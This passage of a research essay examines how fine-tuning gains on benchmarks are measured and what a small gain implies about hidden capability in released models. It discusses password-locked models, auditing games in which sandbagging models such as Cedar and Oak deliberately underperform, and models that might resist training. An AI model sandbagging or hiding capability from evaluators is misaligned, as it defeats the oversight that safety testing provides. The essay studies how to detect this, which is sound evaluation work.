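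Changing the suite can change the estimates. When METR introduced an earlier version of the suite and new evaluation software in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. An evaluator who measures the released model on one version and the trained model on another could easily mistake such a shift for a residual gain.

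Equal ratios between time horizons don't always mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

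Errors in the human times matter less for measuring a gain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in them could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that the estimated doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The ratio of a trained model's horizon to its untrained version's should be similarly robust, because both are measured on the same tasks with the same errors.

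### Giving the untuned model a fair test

Composer 2's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank from 8.6 points to 0.7 when the baseline was Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5. The test has 300 tasks (*Intern-S2-Preview*, 2026), so if the runs are independent, the standard error of either difference is a little under 4 points. The 8.6-point gain is therefore statistically significant and the 0.7-point gain is indistinguishable from zero, even though Composer 2's score is the same in both comparisons.

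For SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* report describes a scaffold with six tools and prompts written specifically for work on software projects, and it gives an average score over five runs. Cursor only put a short request to solve the issue before each problem. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists both Cursor's score and the developer's own score for four outside models. All four did worse in Cursor's scaffold, by about 2 points for two Claude models, 6.4 for GLM-5 and 7.9 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor describes Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 as similar on this test and claims a considerable improvement only on Terminal-Bench.

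Cursor's comparison holds the scaffold the same, as the definition of residual gain requires, but part of the 8.6 points comes from Composer 2's familiarity with that scaffold. A fairer method is to run both models in several scaffolds and subtract the released model's best score from the trained model's best. The team should choose each model's scaffold on separate development tasks, because choosing on the test tasks would favor scores that were high by chance.

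Settings inside the scaffold can matter just as much. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview, a version of it that an outside team had trained for agentic coding. DeepSWE-Preview is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At each model's recommended temperature, the trained model led by 10.5 points in the scaffold it had trained in, 34.4% to 23.9%. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, it trailed by 3.1 points in the same scaffold. Someone who set the temperature to zero to reduce noise would have concluded that the training did harm, and the noise was no smaller at that setting.

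The token budget should be large enough for both models' scores to level off, because an equal budget is unfair if it cuts off one model much more often than the other. A team can check this without rerunning the agents at each smaller budget. METR gave its agents a generous budget without telling them its size, and could then work out what each would have scored with fewer tokens. This method doesn't show how well an agent would plan around a budget it knew about.

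### When training tasks resemble test tasks

Overlap between the training and test tasks can raise a model's score without making it better at new tasks. Suppose 25 of 500 test tasks also appear in the training data, and the model's success rate on them rises from 40% to 100% because it has memorised the solutions. The total score rises by 3 points even if the model has learned nothing else. Overlap in the developer's own training shrinks the measured gain, because the released model starts with a higher score and has less room to improve. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after it found that leading models could reproduce correct fixes from memory.

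The test environment can also leak answers. *Intern-S2-Preview* changed the official SWE-Bench Pro environment so that agents could not read the correct fix in the project's history. An agent that learned during RL to look for such shortcuts would score higher on an unprotected test.

Removing exact duplicates still leaves tasks that closely resemble the training data, and this can greatly change the measured gain. Makora's 100 training problems produced a gain of about 5 points or about 20, depending on their source. Both figures may be correct, but the larger one applies only to problems like those the model was trained on. Tests written after a team has collected its training data give stronger evidence. Surge had three independent sets of such tasks, and the pooled gain on those alone was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

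### A minimal reporting standard

A team that reports a residual gain should at least do the following:

- Run both models on the same tasks, several times each, and publish every result so that others can do the paired analysis. This includes runs that crashed. Surge left out eight crashed runs of its trained model on Terminal-Bench 3, and counting them as failures reduces the gain from 10.7 points to 9.4.
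- Give both models the same token budget, large enough for their scores to level off, and equally good scaffolds and settings.
- Test on held-out tasks, including some that differ in kind from the training tasks, and describe how it checked for overlap.
- Repeat the training at least three times. A team that cannot afford this should state that its interval covers only one trained model.
- Report pass@k as well as pass@1.

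The last item costs nothing extra once a team has made several attempts at each task. If c of m attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts is a success is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. Averaging this over all the tasks gives pass@k. For DeepSWE-Preview, in the scaffold it had trained in, pass@1 was 34.4% and pass@5 was 52.9%. If further training raised pass@1 to 50% and left pass@5 unchanged, the model would mainly have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve within a few attempts.

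Meeting the rest of the standard takes a lot of compute. Testing the released model and three trained ones five times on each of 500 tasks requires 10,000 attempts, while Surge's entire training run used about 14,000.

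## What a small gain says about hidden capability

A team that makes those 10,000 attempts will know fairly precisely how much its own training added. To conclude from a gain of, say, two points that the model has little hidden capability, the team must also assume two things that careful measurement does not establish: that its training was good enough to produce a large gain if there was much to find, and that the hidden capability would show on the tasks it used.

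The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody with similar resources would get much more out of the model, which is what a developer wants to know before publishing the weights. Or it could mean that the model could not do much more, even in situations the evaluator never tried. Either claim can be false while the other is true. Months of RL might teach a model to write exploits that it cannot write now, which would refute the claim about outsiders without showing that the released model had any hidden capability. A model might also have an ability that appears only in circumstances no outsider has thought to test.

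### What people can extract and what a model might do

Redwood Research divides elicitation by purpose in much the same way. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a person could achieve by prompting, equipping or fine-tuning a model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might behave on its own if something in real use brings out behaviour the test did not.

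Both use the same techniques, but they need different arguments. To estimate the most that people could do, an evaluator compares their labour and skill with the test team's. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors playing attackers. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for, and each of them is probably more skilled. If they gain only two points, lone terrorists are unlikely to gain many more. But the whole open-source community can do more than the contractors, and it will keep publishing better methods. A developer that keeps its weights on secure servers can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to what it finds, but a developer that has published its weights cannot take them back.

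To put an upper bound on what a model can do, an evaluator has to show that the training addressed whatever was holding the model back. Redwood gives a hypothetical example of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only at colluding with other models, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the underperformance. The evaluator then sees the same low score and small gain as if the model were unable to collude.

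SFT can also fail for ordinary reasons on tasks that it does reach. Apart from the risk of teaching a model human methods that do not suit it, Redwood describes three:

- Good demonstrations are expensive, and the handful that a team can afford may be too few.
- A model that underperforms only on rare occasions has almost the same average loss as one that never does, so training may leave the problem in place. This matters if a single success at a dangerous task is enough to cause harm.
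- Some abilities may be out of reach of the evaluator's training. A future model might be able to learn on the job for a month because it generalises from shorter periods, even though nobody can train it directly over such a long one.

Redwood is more optimistic when a simple rule would fix the underperformance. For instance, it takes very few examples to end refusals, and the change should carry over to similar tasks. But Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", so an evaluator has to test the method as well as the model.

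### How the method's sensitivity changes the conclusion

A small calculation shows how much depends on the method. Suppose that, before training, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a large hidden capability. If it has none, the training will produce a small gain 95% of the time. Let s be the method's sensitivity, the chance that it produces a large gain when there is a large capability to find. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model still has a large hidden capability after a small gain is

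0.20 × (1 − s) / (0.20 × (1 − s) + 0.80 × 0.95)

The table gives the result for three sensitivities, and repeats the calculation for an evaluator who started at 50%.

| Sensitivity | Chance of hidden capability, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% |
| 10% | 19% | 49% |

If the fine-tuning method is sensitive enough to bring out hidden capability, a small gain is sufficient evidence for most purposes that the model has little of it. Otherwise, the evaluator spends the training budget and learns little. Estimates of sensitivity also have to account for the test's statistical power, because training can bring out a capability that the test has too few tasks to detect.

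An evaluator who thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 10% should reason as if it were 50%. The chance of missing the capability is then also 50%, and the answer is 12%.

Trying a second method helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first's. If two methods each have a sensitivity of 50% and fail independently, small gains from both reduce the chance of hidden capability from 20% to about 6%. If both rely on the same poor demonstrations, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance may stay close to 12%, where it was after one small gain.

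### Testing the method on locked models

The direct way to measure sensitivity is a positive control, in which a team tests whether the method can find a capability it knows is hidden in a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual way to make such a model in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's score with the password shows how much capability there is to recover.

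The researchers password-locked models with about seven billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. For tasks with long answers, SFT on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information. Unlocking one area usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

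The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weak model, performance often stayed well below the password score no matter how many the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this limitation weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Evaluators of a frontier model will often have no better model to provide demonstrations.

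RL worked without demonstrations, but only if the locked model succeeded often enough to provide something to reinforce. RL recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that could hardly solve anything. If a model's hidden skill never shows in its own attempts, RL gets the same uninformative groups of attempts that make training on very hard tasks wasteful.

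The capability behind these locks was probably easier to recover than a naturally hidden one would be. Greenblatt and colleagues had recently trained the strong behaviour into the model, which may have left it unusually easy to bring back. In a toy experiment, tiny models that had been locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

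In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made locked models that were harder to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for code generation, fine-tuning unlocked the model but prompting did not. It also describes a 2026 experiment by Ryd and colleagues, in which SFT on a weak model's examples, followed by RL with the weak model as the grader, recovered almost all the hidden performance of locked models. The combination makes sense because even poor examples can get a model to make a serious attempt at a task, and RL can then improve on the attempts.

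### An auditing game with one selective model

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models they had locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether evaluators could identify such models themselves. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify the underperforming models, first in 160 person-hours without training the models, and then in 80 more hours in which it could fine-tune them.

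Without training, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and missed a sandbagger called Cedar, which imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tests. Prompting didn't help, because it improved Cedar less than it improved some of the innocent models.

Training worked much better. For each test, the team repeatedly trained Cedar on one correct solution from a Claude model, which raised its score above the one it reached with its password. Training on one test also brought out much of Cedar's performance on others. For instance, training on a single answer to a graduate-level science question added 17 points to its score on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles that the model solves with tools.

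The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on those hacking puzzles. The team did not have time to set up training on tool use, so it trained Oak on other tests. It found no improvement on the puzzles and concluded that Oak was not sandbagging. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single solved puzzle, and its score rose by 35 points.

Oak is close to the case Redwood imagined, and it is a warning for evaluators of dangerous agents. These evaluators often train models on substitute tasks because the tasks that matter are too scarce, too sensitive or too hard to demonstrate. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on easier security challenges. This would probably reveal a weakness that affected hacking in general, but it might miss one that affected only the hardest attacks.

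Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models. As a rough calculation, if every detection rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, detecting two sandbaggers out of two would give an expected rate of 75%. An evaluator who saw a 20% chance that a model was hiding capability would then lower it to about 6% after a small gain. But this estimate applies only to SFT with a correct demonstration from the test itself. Training the models to stop refusing recovered no hidden capability from either sandbagger, although earlier studies had some success with this method on training data closer to the tests.

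### When the training does damage

Finke and colleagues locked a 35-billion-parameter model that looks for security flaws in C and C++ programs. An ordinary copy correctly described 71% of the hard flaws in the test, while a locked copy described about 1%. Ten rounds of questioning by a weaker model raised the locked copy's score to 39% without any training.

SFT on text from the same weaker model also recovered some of the locked copy's hidden ability, though the weaker model itself found only 8% of the hard flaws. The ordinary copy found 71%. Training on the weaker model's answers to general chat questions raised the locked copy to 31%, recovering less than half of the hidden ability. Two short training steps on the weaker model's mostly wrong answers to hard flaw-finding problems raised the locked copy to 61%.

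But the same chat training reduced the ordinary copy from 71% to 32%. The locked copy had therefore recovered nearly all the capability that an unlocked model keeps after this training. The training had removed the lock, and the remaining shortfall came from damage the training did to the model. Training on the flaw-finding answers also harmed the ordinary copy, which fell to 24%, far below the locked copy's 61%.

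A control should therefore include an unlocked copy of the model trained in the same way. Without one, an evaluator cannot tell whether a method failed to find a hidden ability or found it and damaged it. Real evaluations carry the same risk, since losses like those Li and colleagues measured can cancel a gain from hidden ability and leave a net change close to zero.

Fine-tuning that works on locked models may also fail on a model that resists training, whether its developer built it to resist or it does so deliberately.

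There is little evidence on how sensitive fine-tuning is to hidden capability in agents. Most of the controls concern single answers or short tasks, and they hide one kind of behaviour behind one kind of lock. A real agent may fall short because it gives up early, loses track of a requirement or tests its work badly. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* included a positive control for RL on web agents, but only with small models. Cognition's two rounds of training on Kimi K3 provide an accidental control for a large model. The second round added so much more than the first that the first cannot have been very sensitive to what training could add.

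### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Oak gained 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from its password, so the other 22 points did not come from capability locked by the password. Models with no hidden capability also improved, in two cases by 10 points. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that a model had hidden capability.

With a sensitivity of 90% and a starting chance of 20%, a large gain raises the chance of a large hidden capability to 82% if only 5% of models without one show such a gain. If 30% of them do, because the training teaches them something or corrects a bad habit, the chance rises to only 43%. After a small gain, the chance is 2.6% in the first case and 3.4% in the second.

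Whether training revealed a skill or taught it matters most for the claim about the model, because a released model can use a skill it already has but not one it would need more training to learn. Both kinds of skill count for the claim about outsiders, though teaching a skill usually takes more training than revealing one.

#### Many attempts at the same task

One way to tell whether fine-tuning added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable is to give the model many attempts before fine-tuning. A model that solves a task once in every 500 attempts on average will look incapable in an ordinary test, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 50%, it has made an existing ability more reliable.

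Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained by RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because the team found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved.

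Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new ways of reasoning. If this holds for agents, a gain from RL mostly reveals capability the model already had, and an evaluator could estimate that capability by sampling the released model more times on each task.

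Newer evidence is more mixed. In *Ring-Zero* (a 2026 report on a trillion-parameter model trained by RL on mathematics), pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. RL may therefore both add new abilities and make existing ones more reliable, with the new abilities coming first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving a model a teacher's help on problems near the edge of its ability before RL. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

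Agents may also differ from models that answer in one go, because what an agent finds in one step determines what it can do in the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained one copy of a 7B search agent by RL and another by SFT, both on the same 200 questions. They then gave the untrained agent and both trained copies 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The untrained agent solved 77 of the questions at least once, the RL copy 81 and the SFT copy 73.

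The numbers are too small to support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that RL expands what an agent can do. The RL agent gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems that neither agent had trained on, three questions changed in each direction. An agent with a 1% success rate also has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the agent may have been able to solve some of the "new" questions before training. There is stronger evidence for a difference between the training methods. The RL agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent did not, while the reverse happened only once. An evaluator who used only SFT would have concluded that training made this agent worse.

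Results for coding agents support the same conclusion. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports that SFT followed by RL raised pass@1 from 31.9% to 43.0% and pass@8 from 46.7% to 60.7%. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also reports that the best of several attempts kept improving on problems held out from training. The untrained models might still have solved the same tasks in a thousand attempts, but few teams can check this with agents that run for hours.

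Even a thousand attempts per question may not show whether RL added a capability or the model already had it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured pass@1024 before and after RL on two years of a mathematics competition. The score rose on one year's questions and fell on the other's. Neither change was statistically significant, and both came from a handful of questions that were each solved about once in a thousand attempts.

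At success rates this low, the difference between a latent skill and a missing one is a matter of degree. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "effective support expansion" for training that makes a useful behaviour reliably reachable, even if its probability was never exactly zero. The term suits evaluators because they care about how much effort a success takes. A skill that works once in a thousand attempts is useful to someone who can check each result automatically, but usually not to someone attacking a live system.

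#### How much training it took

The amount of data is a second clue. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model absorbs from its training examples, called excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test)

The first term is the model's loss on example i just before it learns from it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the model's losses on four training examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model averages 0.5 bits on new examples, it has absorbed 3 bits.

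Their toy models show why drawing out a latent skill should take less data than teaching a new one. A model that has already learned eight possible rules may need only one well-chosen example to identify which one applies. But if a task requires 100 separate pieces of knowledge and each example teaches one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to cover them all. By this reasoning, a single solved puzzle can hardly have taught Oak much about hacking, so most of its 35 points probably came from abilities it already had.

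Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes a similar argument about models in general. Teams once tried to teach models mathematics with up to 14.3 million worked examples, yet RL on a few thousand problems later gave much better results. On this view, the models already had the knowledge from pretraining, and RL only had to bring it out. According to the post, later training can also teach new skills, but it is hard to know when a skill is really new because models have already seen so much text.

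Counting tasks understates how much training RL involves, because the model learns from many attempts at each task. The type of data also matters. In Makora's training of GPT-5, 100 problems that closely matched the test helped almost as much as 1,000 from a general collection. This looks more like bringing out an existing skill than teaching a new one.

The failed attempts may be a better guide to hidden capability than the number of tasks or attempts. Near-misses like Kimi's in Surge's tests suggest that the model already has the knowledge, while repeated failure at the first step doesn't suggest this.

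### What a small gain does support

A small gain from fine-tuning can support a claim about what outsiders could achieve if the claim specifies the domain, method and budget. For example, OpenAI's experiment is good evidence that a team with a similar budget and a few hundred security puzzles would not have made gpt-oss-120b much better at professional hacking challenges. It is weaker evidence about a team with ten thousand varied security tasks, and almost no evidence about a different skill, such as planning fraud. The biology half of the study is a partial positive control because it shows that OpenAI's team could bring out knowledge that refusals had hidden. It does not show that the team would have found a hacking skill that the model failed to use.

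The claim should also include a date, because better training can make it outdated within months, as happened when Cognition's second round of training on Kimi K3 surpassed the first.

An evaluator can conclude even less if they can access a closed model only through SFT and their demonstrations come from a weaker model. A small gain then suggests that others limited to the same service and similar data would also gain little. It is weak evidence of what the developer could do with RL, or what a thief could do with the weights.

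The claim about the model needs separate evidence from each dangerous domain, since Oak showed that training on other tasks can miss a selective weakness. It also needs a control on the same kind of task. Suppose an evaluator trains an agent by RL on 1,500 security tasks and gains two points, with a confidence interval that excludes any gain above five. The evaluator also locks ten copies of the agent on similar tasks, each in a different way, and the same training recovers most of the hidden performance in nine of them. The expected sensitivity is then about 83%, and a 20% chance of a large hidden capability falls to about 4%. That figure applies only to security tasks of this kind and to hidden abilities that behave roughly like the locked ones, so the chance for the agent's other skills is unchanged.
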